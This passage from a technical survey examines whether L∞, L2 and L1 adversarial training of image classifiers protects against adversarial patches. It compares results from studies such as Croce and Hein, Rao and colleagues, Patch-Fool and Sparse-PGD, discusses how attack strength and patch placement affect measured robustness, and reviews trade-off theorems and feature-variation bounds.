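Even a perfect map of the gradient at the original image would not predict the effect of a patch on a deep network, because the gradient changes along the way. If m(x) is the correct class's lead on image x, the full effect of a change δ is

m(x + δ) − m(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇m(x + tδ)·δ dt

Here t runs from the original image at 0 to the attacked image at 1. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same at every t. For a network trained against L∞ attacks of size 4/255, those attacks cover only the first 1.6% of the path to a patch that changes pixel values by the full range. Beyond that point, nothing in the training objective keeps the gradient small, and a patch attacker searches for directions in which the gradient grows.

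The approximation in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* has the same limit, since its error grows with the square of the change. Raising the change in a single pixel value from 4/255 to 1 multiplies the change by about 64 and its square by about 4,000.

The gradient could stay small beyond the budget, and the partial protection seen in experiments suggests that it often does to some extent. We cannot infer from a network's robustness to noise how far beyond the budget its gradient stays small.

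### Adding L1 training

An L1 budget allows an attacker to make large changes to a few values. A linear classifier withstands L1 noise if its margin m exceeds ε₁‖w‖∞, where ε₁ is the L1 budget and ‖w‖∞ is the largest absolute weight. L1 training therefore discourages large individual weights, which L∞ training permits.

*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) uses L1 budgets of 12 on CIFAR-10 and 255 on ImageNet. The ImageNet budget includes every 9×9 patch, since such a patch changes 243 values by at most 1 each. The table shows the largest full-range square patch that a linear classifier is guaranteed to withstand under each budget.

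| Budget on ImageNet | Weights spread evenly | Weights concentrated under the patch |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 4/255 | 28×28 | None |
| L2, 3 | 19×19 | 1×1 |
| L1, 255 | 9×9 | 9×9 |

L1 robustness guarantees less than L∞ robustness when the weights are spread evenly, but its guarantee does not depend on where the weights are. Combining the two does not increase the size of the largest patch the model is guaranteed to resist, because the weights could satisfy both conditions and still all lie under a patch slightly larger than 9×9.

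Croce and Hein's training method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), uses either L1 or L∞ noise for each batch. When adapting an existing model, it more often uses whichever type currently causes more errors. The method never trains on L2 noise, because a linear classifier that withstands both L1 and L∞ noise also withstands L2 noise up to at least √(ε₁ε∞), where ε∞ is the L∞ budget. This follows from the inequality ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁‖w‖∞. The bound is about 0.61 for the CIFAR-10 budgets and 2 for the ImageNet ones.

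The prediction from the linear case worked well for deep networks, at least for attacks of roughly the size used in training. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with E-AT scored 66.4% against L2 attacks of size 0.5, close to the 68.7% of a model trained on those attacks.

Patches are a harder test because they far exceed the budgets. Croce and Hein tested larger networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 5×5 patches in positions the attacker chose and one-pixel-wide frames around the image. The table gives accuracy in percent and the factor by which each attack can exceed the training budget.

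| Training | Patch size ÷ budget | Accuracy, patch | Frame size ÷ budget | Accuracy, frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | – | 8.1 | – | 2.6 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 32 | 21.6 | 32 | 26.2 |
| L2, 0.5 | 17 | 25.0 | 39 | 17.7 |
| L1, 12 | 6 | 41.3 | 31 | 21.1 |
| L1 and L∞ (E-AT) | – | 37.7 | – | 30.5 |

L1 training was clearly the best single-norm defense against the patch, which exceeds the L1 budget by a smaller factor than it exceeds the other budgets. This advantage disappeared against the frame, which covers 12% of the image, compared with 2.4% for the patch, and exceeds the L1 and L∞ budgets by about the same factor. These results fit the idea that training protects less the further an attack exceeds its budget, but three kinds of training are too few to establish a rule.

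Adding L1 noise to L∞ training raised accuracy against patches from 21.6% to 37.7% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 81.9% to 79.1%. Adding L∞ noise to L1 training did not help against the patch. Four other methods that trained on L1, L2 and L∞ noise scored 34.6% to 36.8%, also below L1 training alone. Chance could explain some of these small differences, but they agree with the linear calculation. A developer who also wants robustness to L∞ noise still has reason to prefer E-AT, since L1 training alone gives much less of it.

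On ImageNet, E-AT can add L1 robustness to an L∞-trained model in a single pass through the training data. It raised one ResNet-50's accuracy under L1 noise of 255 from 0.0% to 24.0%, while accuracy under L∞ noise fell only from 29.8% to 27.3%. Croce and Hein did not test the ImageNet models on patches. A 16×16 patch can have an L1 size of 768, about three times the L1 budget of 255, so E-AT would probably improve robustness to such patches but not fully protect against them.

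### From patches back to noise

In a linear classifier, robustness to patches also implies robustness to noise. Suppose that no patch covering a share f of the image can change the prediction, wherever it is. For every such patch, r times the absolute weight under it must be less than m. If 1/f patches tile the image exactly, adding up these inequalities gives

r‖w‖₁ < m/f, so m > f·r·‖w‖₁

No patch-sized region has much weight, so the total weight must be small too. This is the condition for withstanding L∞ noise of size f·r.

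For the rectangles that Wu and colleagues used in ROA training on faces, f is about 10% and r is 0.5. A linear classifier that resisted all of these rectangles would also resist L∞ noise of about 0.05, or 13/255. That figure assumes the rectangles fit the image exactly, but covering a 224×224 picture takes fifteen 100×50 rectangles, which lowers the guarantee to about 8.5/255.

The ROA-trained face models scored 0% at 8/255 and between 0.4% and 3.4% at 4/255, well within the guarantee. Yet they scored 96% to 98% under universal patches covering 10% of the image. Universal patches are fairly weak attacks, so these scores do not prove that every rectangle was harmless. But the models also resisted the eyeglass attack, which is specific to each image, and a weak test probably does not explain such a large gap.

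Lo and Patel's ROA-trained video model has a similar gap. It was trained against rectangles that can change pixels to any value, and sixteen of them cover a frame. A linear model that resisted one such rectangle at any position would therefore withstand noise of about 16/255 across the whole frame. The video model scored 69.0% under the rectangles but only 12.5% under noise of 4/255.

The linear prediction was more accurate for road signs than for faces. The training rectangles covered about 5% of a 32×32 image, which implies resistance to noise of about 5/255. The ROA-trained models resisted noise of 4/255 fairly well, and at 8/255 they scored 39% to 47%, compared with 25% for the undefended model. The sign classifier had only three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, so it may have behaved more like a linear model than the much deeper face network did.

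### How a network can resist patches but not noise

The face and video models must have relied on something nonlinear. One possibility is a cap on how much any region can contribute to the decision. Suppose a classifier divides an image into ten regions, each of which adds between −1 and +1 to the correct class's lead. On a clean image every region adds +1, for a lead of 10. A patch over one region can lower the lead only to 8, however large its changes are. Faint noise that flips every region's contribution to −1 lowers the lead to −10. The tiling argument fails for this classifier because a region can be very sensitive to small changes and still have a limited effect.

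The defense in *PatchGuard* (2020) deliberately uses this kind of limit. It relies on networks with small receptive fields, meaning that each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image. If a patch is p pixels wide, each receptive field is q pixels wide and neighboring fields are s pixels apart, the patch can affect at most

⌈(p + q − 1)/s⌉

features in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. To change the prediction through so few features, the attacker has to make their values abnormally high. The defense looks for a small window of such values and masks it before classifying the image. Noise can affect every feature slightly, so masking one window would do little against it.

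ROA training may similarly teach an ordinary network to ignore abnormally strong local signals, but Wu and colleagues did not examine their models' internal features. In some of their other tests, ROA training also helped against heart- and triangle-shaped patches and against an L0 attack, which changes a limited number of pixels. These results are consistent with the idea. On video, though, the gain against scattered pixels was small, so a general resistance to large local changes cannot be the whole explanation.

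In transformers, attention gives a patch another way to affect how the model processes the rest of the image. Each part of the image receives a weighted average of signals from all the parts, so a small patch that attracts most of the weight can replace much of the information from the rest of the picture. Khanal and colleagues argue that patches do their damage this way and designed their filter to stop it. Removing the attention-guided part of the filter lowered robust accuracy from 51.7% to 48.3%. That modest drop shows that the component is useful, but the experiment did not measure how patches change attention. In Croce and Hein's ImageNet tests, the L∞-trained DeiT-S, a transformer, outscored the L∞-trained ResNet-50, so attention does not make transformers uniformly worse against patches.

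Lo and Patel's MultiBN provides the most direct evidence that the scale of internal signals matters. Its branches for physical attacks and Lp noise differ only in how they rescale and shift those signals, yet only the branch for physical attacks resisted ROA.

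## How much does the answer depend on the test?

L∞-trained classifiers kept most of their clean accuracy under Pintor and colleagues' patches, but less than a third under Croce and Hein's. In *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), patches fooled two L∞-trained image encoders about 96% of the time. These studies differ in their attacks as well as their models. The table compares the main tests.

| Study | Task | Training | Patch area | Patch fitted to | Attack |
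|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Faces, road signs | L∞, fixed or rising budget | 5% to 20% | All images | Adaptive |
| Lo and Patel | Video clips | L∞, 4/255 | 7% | One video | Untargeted, 5 steps, adaptive |
| Rao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, road signs | Patches only | 6% | One image | Untargeted, up to 1,000 steps, adaptive |
| Croce and Hein | ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 0.5% | One image | Untargeted, 20 to 500 steps per position, adaptive |
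| Croce and Hein | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255; L2, 0.5; L1, 12 | 2.4% | One image | Adaptive |
| *Patch-Fool* | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 and 4/255 | 0.5% to 2% | One image | Untargeted, 250 steps, adaptive |
| Pintor and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 5% | All images | Targeted, transferred |
| *Sparse-PGD* | CIFAR-10 | L0, 20 pixels | 2.4% | One image | Untargeted, up to 10,000 steps, adaptive |
| Li and colleagues | Object detection | L∞, 4/255 | 1% to 5% of the object's box | One object | Adaptive |

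No two rows of the table use the same test. Within a study, the defended and undefended models usually face the same attack, but a weak attack can still distort the comparison. Experiments on patch training show that it overstates some models' robustness more than others'.

### More attack steps

Rao and colleagues trained small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs in 43 classes. Their patches were 8×8 pixels on a 32×32 image, and the training attack ran for 25 steps. They attacked the CIFAR-10 models with patches in random positions and varied the number of steps, restarting each attack three times. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified.

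| Training | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 96.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Patches with random contents | 54.7 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 97.5 |
| Adversarial patches, fixed position | 31.2 | 43.3 | 63.8 | 73.9 |
| Adversarial patches, random positions | 16.4 | 18.1 | 37.9 | 57.2 |

For the model in the last row, going from 10 to 100 steps raised the error by less than 2 points, but at 1,000 steps the error was more than three times as high. A tester who stopped at 100 steps could reasonably have concluded that the attack had converged. Using 30 restarts instead of three also raised the error under the 100-step attack, from 18.1% to 33.0%.

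The 10-step attack exaggerated the benefit of training because it was already enough to defeat the undefended model. The gap between the first and last rows is 80 points at 10 steps and 43 at 1,000. Training on patches with random contents seemed to prevent almost half of the errors at 10 steps but prevented hardly any at 1,000.

Patch attacks may need many steps partly because pixel values may have to change so much. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022), a study of patches on vision transformers, used steps of 8/255. A pixel needs 32 steps of that size to go from black to white, but a single one uses up a noise budget of 4/255. An attack with five steps may therefore be passable for noise but very poor for patches.

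Rao and colleagues tested no L∞-trained model, so their results do not show whether such a model's error would rise as steeply with longer attacks. If it did, short attacks would overstate the partial protection from L∞ training. This is unlikely to account for the gains Croce and Hein found, since their attack ran for up to 500 steps at each of the most promising positions. Wu and colleagues' stop-sign attack ran for 1,000 steps.

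### Where the patch goes

To search for the patch's location, Rao and colleagues try moving it two pixels in each of four directions after each gradient step, and make the move that raises the loss most. This takes four extra passes through the network per step. A faster version tries only one random direction. The patch may not cover the central 10×10 pixels.

The next table shows the percentage of images misclassified when the attacker had to use one fixed patch position, started from random positions, or also ran the full search. An image counts as misclassified if any of 33 attempts succeeded.

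| Training | CIFAR-10: fixed / random / search | Road signs: fixed / random / search |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 99.9 / 100.0 / 100.0 | 12.5 / 95.4 / 98.8 |
| Fixed position | 63.4 / 82.1 / 85.1 | 3.0 / 85.6 / 93.9 |
| Random positions | 51.0 / 60.9 / 63.3 | 3.4 / 11.3 / 16.4 |
| Full search | 27.9 / 39.6 / 45.1 | 3.3 / 7.4 / 10.6 |

On road signs, the undefended model's error was 12.5% when the patch stayed in a fixed position and 98.8% when the attacker could move it. A fixed-position test alone would have made even this model look fairly robust. Training with the patch in one fixed position gave almost no protection against an attacker who could choose another.

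The search made the attack only slightly stronger than random positions did, probably because 33 random starts already cover much of the border. The search made more difference in training. On CIFAR-10, the model trained with full search had an error of 45.1% under the strongest attack, compared with 63.3% for the model trained with random positions.

That comparison favors the search, which used five times as many forward passes per training step. Rao and colleagues therefore repeated it with 50 forward passes for every method. On CIFAR-10, random placement with 50 steps gave an error of 35.7%, while full search with 10 steps gave 56.5%, so more steps in training evidently helped more than better positions. On road signs, the search that needed less computation did best, at 10.4%.

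Larger images have far more positions for a patch, which makes it easier to test a poor one. Kimhi and colleagues' benchmark pasted ten ready-made patches, in three sizes, at every second pixel of all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A 50×50 patch has 7,744 such positions in a 224×224 image, and a test with random placement tries only one of them. The choice of position can also distort comparisons between architectures. Using a patch that filled one grid square, *Patch-Fool* reduced an ordinary ResNet-18 to 20.4% accuracy at random positions and 12.7% at positions chosen from the gradient. Position mattered less for DeiT-S, a transformer, which fell to 7.4% at random positions and 6.3% at gradient-chosen ones.

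### Clean accuracy

Rao and colleagues found that patch training reduced accuracy on clean images little or not at all. On CIFAR-10, the undefended model had a clean error of 9.7%, and the patch-trained models had errors of 8.7% to 10.1%. On road signs, the undefended model had an error of 2.7%, and no patch-trained model did worse. They suggest that patched images are so different from clean ones that learning to classify them does not interfere with classifying clean images.

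This does not hold everywhere, since ROA training lowered the clean accuracy of Lo and Patel's video model by about 6 points. But L∞ training usually lowers it more, so the choice of score affects the comparison. A developer choosing a model needs to know its accuracy under attack, and a researcher studying robustness also needs to know the share of its clean accuracy that the model keeps.

### The size of the patch

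A patch can be too small or too large to reveal a difference between models. *Patch-Fool* attacked the same networks with different numbers of 16×16-pixel squares, each covering about 0.5% of the image. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without a defense and then with L∞ training at 4/255.

| Squares filled | DeiT-Ti | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 → 66.4 | 71.8 → 60.1 |
| 1 | 4.0 → 22.5 | 12.7 → 23.5 |
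| 2 | 0.1 → 6.3 | 2.6 → 11.6 |
| 4 | 0.0 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 2.7 |

For DeiT-Ti, a small transformer, the benefit of L∞ training fell from 18 points with one square to less than 1 point with four. A study that tested only four squares would have supported the view that L∞ training does nothing against patches, even though the training gave partial protection against one square.

Patch size may explain part of the disagreement between Lo and Patel, whose rectangle covered 7% of each frame, and Croce and Hein, whose patch covered 0.5%. It can't explain all of it, because Wu and colleagues found a benefit on faces at 20% coverage and harm at 5%, though only with universal patches.

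### Universal and transferred patches

Rao and colleagues also made universal patches for CIFAR-10, each designed to make a model predict one particular class. For one target class, the error was 74.8% for the undefended model and 9.1% for the model trained with full search, close to the latter's clean error of 8.8%. Image-specific patches raised the trained model's error to 45.1%. Testing with universal patches alone would have suggested that patch training had solved the problem.

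Universal patches also take a long time to make, which tempts researchers to make only one per model. *IPG* reports that the usual procedure took 49 hours to make one patch against a YOLOv5 object detector. Its own method made 25 patches in 113 hours, with an average success rate of 60%, compared with 67% for the single patch. If a tester has only one patch and its optimization goes badly, the model looks robust, as probably happened with Li and colleagues' undefended FCOS detector. Testing with several patches, even slightly weaker ones, would reduce that risk.

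Testing a network with patches made for a different one can hide its weakness almost completely. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) used a ResNet-50 to make universal 50×50 patches, each meant to make the network predict a chosen class. The patches succeeded on 94.9% of new images shown to the same ResNet but on only 3.3% of images shown to VGG, an older convolutional network. But patches of the same size made by repeatedly querying VGG itself succeeded 71% to 73% of the time.

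Pintor and colleagues' patches were also 50×50 and transferred from other models. L∞-trained models gave the attacker's chosen answer less than 1% of the time, but the VGG result shows that a low transfer rate is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who has access to the model.

### When gradients mislead

In some models, the gradient that PGD follows doesn't lead it to a successful attack, even though one exists nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking. More PGD steps may not help, since every step relies on these misleading gradients.

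Sparse-RS avoids the problem by using random search. It is a black-box attack because it uses only the model's class scores. Its patch version starts with a patch of randomly colored squares. It then tries one random change at a time, either recoloring a small square inside the patch or moving the whole patch, and keeps the change only if the correct class's lead shrinks. For untargeted attacks, it tries four recolorings for every move. The recolored squares and the moves get smaller over time.

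Random search is valuable mainly as a check. Croce and colleagues found that gradient attacks worked better for patches on ordinary ImageNet models. With a 20×20 patch and 10,000 queries, random search fooled VGG on 87.8% of images and a ResNet on 79.5%. The gradient attack of Rao and colleagues, with full access to the models, reached 98.3% and 82.2%. *Give Me Your Attention* compared the two kinds of attack on seven ImageNet models, and 250 steps of PGD left lower accuracy than random search on all of them. On one model, accuracy was 31.2% under PGD and 65.9% under random search.

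Croce and colleagues ran their patch comparisons on models with standard training. They tested Lp-trained models only against changes to scattered pixels, where random search found weaknesses that a gradient attack had missed. When the attacker could change 24 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, an L2-trained model scored 31.3% under the gradient attack and 14.3% under random search. An L1-trained model scored 27.3% and 19.0%.

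*Sparse-PGD* later developed a better gradient attack for scattered pixels, which beat random search on L1- and L2-trained models. On all four L∞-trained models, random search was still slightly stronger, leaving 6.1% to 8.5% accuracy, versus 9.0% to 9.9% for the better of two gradient variants. The gap was much wider for one L0-trained model, which scored 75.3% under the gradient attack and 36.2% under random search, so testing it with gradients alone would have doubled its apparent robustness.

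The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of defense. One L∞-trained model in *Sparse-PGD* scored 54.5% under an older attack called SparseFool, 21.4% under an adapted form of PGD, 8.5% under random search and 6.7% under the combined attack.

Gradient masking seems to be less of a problem for patch attacks than for attacks on scattered pixels. In the patch experiments in *Sparse-PGD*, the best gradient attack beat random search on ordinary, L0-trained and patch-trained models. This is probably because a 5×5 patch has only 784 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 image, while there are vastly more ways to choose 20 scattered pixels. The experiments didn't include L∞-, L2- or L1-trained models, so they are only indirect evidence that patch results for those models are reliable.

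No single patch attack is reliably the strongest. The location-optimized attack of Rao and colleagues left a patch-trained ImageNet model with 73.0% accuracy, while the combined attack of *Sparse-PGD* left it with 39.6%. On the L0-trained model, the location-optimized attack was the stronger one, leaving 10.2% accuracy compared with 14.6% under the combined attack. That model's true accuracy under patch attack is therefore at most 10.2%.

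### Tests on newer models

*X-Transfer Attacks* (May 2025) extends the question to CLIP, a family of models that learn to match pictures with text. Many vision-language systems process pictures with a CLIP image encoder. The study tested universal attacks on two encoders, FARE-2 and TeCoA-2, that other researchers had trained on L∞ noise of 2/255.

The patches were untargeted and succeeded 96.2% of the time on FARE-2 and 95.8% on TeCoA-2, averaged over eight tests. The lowest success rate in any test was 88.5%. Universal L2 noise succeeded only 27.0% of the time on average on TeCoA-2.

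L∞ training can have lowered the average success rate of these patches by at most about 4 points, since no attack can succeed more than 100% of the time. L∞-trained classifiers did much better against Pintor and colleagues' patches, which were also universal. The difference may be partly because the training budget here was half the usual 4/255.

The result is strong evidence that L∞ training does not make CLIP encoders safe from patches. It is weaker evidence against partial protection, because a patch that almost always succeeds cannot show whether a model is slightly more robust than an ordinary one. In *Patch-Fool*, the benefit of L∞ training likewise almost vanished once the attacker could use four squares. In Li and colleagues' 2025 detector results, however, L∞ training improved nine of twelve scores.

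### Patches on noisy images

Most of these tests put a patch on an otherwise clean image. *The Unseen Adversaries*, from April 2026, used the ten patches of Pintor and colleagues and added three natural kinds of random noise. Gaussian noise shifts every pixel value by a random amount, shot noise imitates the graininess of a photograph taken in poor light, and impulse noise turns scattered pixels black or white. All ten classifiers were ordinary ImageNet models. The table shows the range of results across the three kinds of noise for four of them.

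| Model | Accuracy, patch alone | Accuracy, patch and noise | Attack success, patch alone | Attack success, patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.9% | 12.5% to 19.7% | 7.0% | 27.7% to 30.3% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 51.6% | 5.3% to 6.9% | 4.5% | 23.8% to 31.2% |
| VGG-16 | 46.5% | 2.7% to 6.9% | 11.7% | 38.9% to 39.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.7% | 62.8% to 68.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% to 5.7% |

Noise alone may account for much of the fall in accuracy, so the attack success rates are more informative. Success evidently means that the model gave the answer the patch was designed to produce. The success rates are far below the error rates. AlexNet, for example, misclassified 92% of the patched images, but the success rate was 26%.

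Random noise alone would seldom make a model predict one particular class out of a thousand, so the rise from 7% to about 30% for ResNet-50 suggests that the noise made the patch more effective, presumably by weakening the evidence for the correct class. A patch can seem nearly harmless when tested alone, even if it would often make the same model predict the attacker's chosen class in poor light.

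L∞-trained models have learned to classify images with faint noise, so they might lose less accuracy than ordinary models when a patch and camera noise occur together. If so, tests on clean images understate both the threat from patches and the value of L∞ training. This is a guess, because none of the ten models was L∞-trained.

### The missing experiment

Lo and Patel came closest to a decisive comparison, but they used five-step attacks and one rectangle size, and they had no L2-trained model.

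A better experiment would take a single architecture, such as ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and train it in five ways: without attacks, on L∞ noise of 4/255, on L2 noise of 3, on patches, and on noise and patches together. Every version should start from the same weights and be trained on the same share of clean images. The adversarially trained versions should also use equal amounts of compute, because Rao and colleagues' results changed so much when they equalized it. Training each version several times would show how much of any gap between versions is due to chance.

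The patches should range from about 0.5% to 10% of the image, or from 16×16 to 71×71 pixels. For each patch size, the attack on each model would combine PGD, a search over positions and random search, and an image would count as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all of them. The number of steps should increase until a tenfold increase makes no difference, since a plateau between 10 and 100 steps was misleading on CIFAR-10. A patch with random contents in the same position would show how many errors come from covering the object alone. The same models would also be tested against L∞ and L2 noise, universal patches made separately for each model, and patches combined with noise.

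The three views predict different results. If the two kinds of robustness are separate, the L∞-trained, L2-trained and undefended models should be equally accurate under patches of every area. If Lp training gives partial protection, the L∞-trained and L2-trained models should do better than the undefended model on small patches and lose that advantage as the patches grow. If noise helps a model learn to resist patches, joint training should beat patch training when the models are tested on patches alone, even if the backbone had no earlier L∞ training.

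The basic version requires a manageable amount of computation. One 1,000-step attack on 1,000 images, for five models and five patch areas, takes 25 million gradient computations, about as many as 20 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Restarts and position searches would multiply that number. With 1,000 images and accuracy near 20%, the 95% margin of error on the gap between two models is about 3.5 points, small enough to detect the gains of 13 to 21 points that Croce and Hein reported.

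## Does robustness to one kind of attack extend to another, or reduce it?

Few experiments have tested noise training directly against patches, but researchers have studied many other pairs of attacks. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained separate models on L∞ noise of 4/255, on L1 noise of about 7.8, and on small rotations and shifts of the whole image. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the values marked "about" are calculated from averages in the paper.

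| Training | L∞ noise | L1 noise | Rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| L∞ noise | 71.0 | about 19 | about 9 |
| L1 noise | 53.4 | 66.2 | – |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.0 | – | about 83 |

Against L∞ noise, L1 training gave three quarters of the protection that L∞ training gave. L∞ training helped much less against L1 noise and hardly helped against rotations. No model did worse than the undefended one, but the undefended model already scored at or near zero, so the others could hardly have done worse.

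On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, L∞ training raised accuracy against L2 noise only from the undefended model's 8.5% to 11.3%. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the network's first layer, which had learned filters that stay at zero until a pixel value passes about 0.3, the noise budget used in training. Most pixels are black, so noise within the budget never activates the filters. An attacker who can change a few pixels by more than 0.3 can easily activate them.

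Patches make this kind of large change. Thresholding is less useful on photographs, though, because it would discard their many intermediate values, which carry information the classifier needs.

### A proof that a trade-off can be unavoidable

These gaps might only mean that training methods are not yet good enough. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no method could do better. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

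- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature x₁, …, x_d follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d and α is a constant.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and α is 2. Each then has a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1, so it is almost useless alone. Their sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label about 98% of the time.

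A classifier that uses only x₀ withstands any L∞ noise below 1, but an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change x₀ from 1 to −1. A classifier that adds up the weak features is hardly affected by that attacker, who can change the sum by at most 2. However, L∞ noise of 0.04 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, and the mean of their sum from 200 to −200.

The theorem states that no classifier can avoid this problem by combining the features in some cleverer way. For L∞ noise of size 2η and L1 noise of size 2, every classifier satisfies

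½(error under L∞ noise + error under L1 noise) ≥ ½

A classifier that ignores the input and always answers +1 does equally well. The proof needs only one attack of each type.

1. The L∞ attacker subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. The weak features now look exactly like those of the opposite class, while x₀ is unchanged.
2. The L1 attacker replaces x₀ with −x₀ and leaves the weak features alone.
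3. A positive example under the L∞ attack has a positive-looking strong feature and negative-looking weak ones. So does a negative example under the L1 attack. The two have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart.
4. Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on these inputs. It is right with probability p under the L∞ attack and 1 − p under the L1 attack.
5. Let q be the probability that it answers +1 on the mirror-image inputs, with a negative-looking strong feature and positive-looking weak ones. Accuracy is then ½(p + 1 − q) under the L∞ attack and ½(q + 1 − p) under the L1 attack. The two always add up to 1.

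A second theorem covers L∞ noise combined with rotations and shifts. The features form a grid, x₀ is normally distributed around y, and the attacker can move x₀ to any of N positions, where it is hard to find among the weak features. Any single classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least ½ minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels give 49 positions. With α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier can keep its error below 10% against the noise and another can do the same against the shifts, but the average error of any single classifier is at least about 42.5%.

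### What the proof would need to cover patches

The L1 attack in the proof changes only one feature, x₀. Although patches don't appear in either theorem, the argument therefore also applies, in this artificial data, to any patch attacker who can cover x₀ and reverse it.

The argument would apply to photographs only if a patch could replace all the strong evidence for one class with strong evidence for another, and faint noise could reverse the evidence everywhere outside it. A noisy image of one class would then look the same as a patched image of the other. People can usually recognize objects under either attack, so the images must still contain evidence that separates the classes, even if that evidence is hard for networks to learn.

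Experimental results also exceed the theorem's limit. Union accuracy could not be above 50% if the theorem's conditions held, but MAX training reached 61.1% on CIFAR-10 against L∞ and L1 noise. For local attacks, Wu and colleagues' ROA-trained sign classifiers scored at least 77% under noise of 4/255 and 90.5% under stickers. These figures could have totaled at most 100% if the two attacks had made different signs indistinguishable. The stickers could cover only a few fixed areas, so a freely placed patch might lower the total.

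Tramèr and Boneh prove that a conflict between robustness to two attacks can persist however much training improves, but they caution that the data in their theorem are much simpler than real images. Whether robustness to noise and robustness to patches conflict in this way depends on the images. Their jointly trained CIFAR-10 models had 100% accuracy on the training data, and they suggest that the models may have memorized these data instead of learning features robust to both attacks. If so, more training data might reduce the robustness lost through joint training.

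### How far an attack moves a model's features

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when robustness to the attack used in training, the source S, extends to a stronger attack, the target T. They treat a model as a feature extractor h followed by a classifier g. The extractor turns an image into a list of numbers, and its variation under a threat model N is

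V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Here N(x) contains every image the attacker can make from x. Variation is therefore the largest distance between the features of any two such images, averaged over the data. If T includes every change in S, then

L_T − L_S ≤ ρσV(h, T)

where L_T and L_S are the average losses under the two attacks, σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. If the target attack cannot move the features far, it cannot raise the loss much.

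A developer who does not know the target cannot measure V(h, T), the variation under that target. The argument therefore requires an expansion function s such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every extractor under consideration. Reducing variation under the source then lowers the upper bound on variation under the target. Dai and colleagues proved that such a function exists for linear extractors and Lp noise, provided that the extractor's strongest response to a change is at most a fixed multiple of its weakest. They did not prove this for deep networks.

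They measured the relationship on 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18 for each source type of noise. Doubling L∞ noise from 8/255 to 16/255 raised variation by a factor of at most 1.72. Adding L2 noise of 0.5 to L∞ noise of 8/255 did not raise it, but adding the same L∞ noise to the L2 noise raised it by a factor of up to 16. Robustness to one type of noise can therefore be much more informative about robustness to a second type than the reverse.

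### What the regularizer gained

The theory suggests adding variation under the source attack to the training loss:

adversarial loss + λ · max over x₁, x₂ in S(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂

The constant λ sets the strength of this penalty (the regularizer). The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, first with ordinary adversarial training and then with the regularizer. "Spatial distortion" is the StAdv attack, which bends the image slightly by moving pixels. The last column shows accuracy when the model must withstand the training attack, StAdv, a change of colors, and larger L∞ and L2 noise.

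| Training | No attack | Training attack | Training attack or spatial distortion | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 82.8 → 72.9 | 47.5 → 48.8 | 4.4 → 18.6 | 2.5 → 12.6 |
| L2, 0.5 | 88.5 → 85.2 | 66.7 → 67.4 | 0.8 → 34.4 | 0.3 → 11.8 |

The regularizer made both models much more robust to an attack that neither had trained on. It also lowered the L∞-trained model's clean accuracy by ten points. For more than 87% of images, each model still failed against at least one attack.

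The bound itself predicts loss poorly. For the L∞-trained model without the regularizer, the bound was 12.85 under noise of 16/255, but the measured loss was only 2.44. For a regularized L2-trained model under L2 noise of 1, the bound was 1.16, which is below the measured loss of 1.51. The gradient search used to estimate variation probably missed the largest differences, since a loss cannot exceed a valid upper bound.

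### Whether patches meet the conditions

The first condition is that the target set of attacks must include the source set. Patch attacks alone do not include L∞ noise, but the condition holds if the target is defined so that the attacker can use either L∞ noise or a patch. The bound then depends on how far a patch can move the features, which training on noise does not measure or directly limit.

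An expansion function would link the effect of patches on the features to the effect of noise, and one is easy to find for a linear extractor. Any two images differ by at most 1 in each value, so 1/32 of their difference is small enough for noise of 8/255 to produce. Because the extractor is linear, patches can spread the features at most 32 times as far as the noise can.

The same bound applies to an attacker who replaces the whole image, so it is far too loose to be useful. Dai and colleagues measured a variation of 0.98 for a regularized L∞-trained ResNet-18. If the network's features behaved linearly, the bound would allow a patch to raise the loss by about 44, while guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3.

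Dai and colleagues did not test the regularizer against patches. It may help, though the bound cannot guarantee that. A useful test would measure variation under patches directly, before and after noise training.

### Scattered pixels, rows and patches

Unlike faint noise, patches change few pixels, and those pixels are next to each other. *Sparse-PGD* separates these two differences by comparing models trained on scattered-pixel attacks with models trained on row or patch attacks. The attacks change similar numbers of pixels but arrange them differently.

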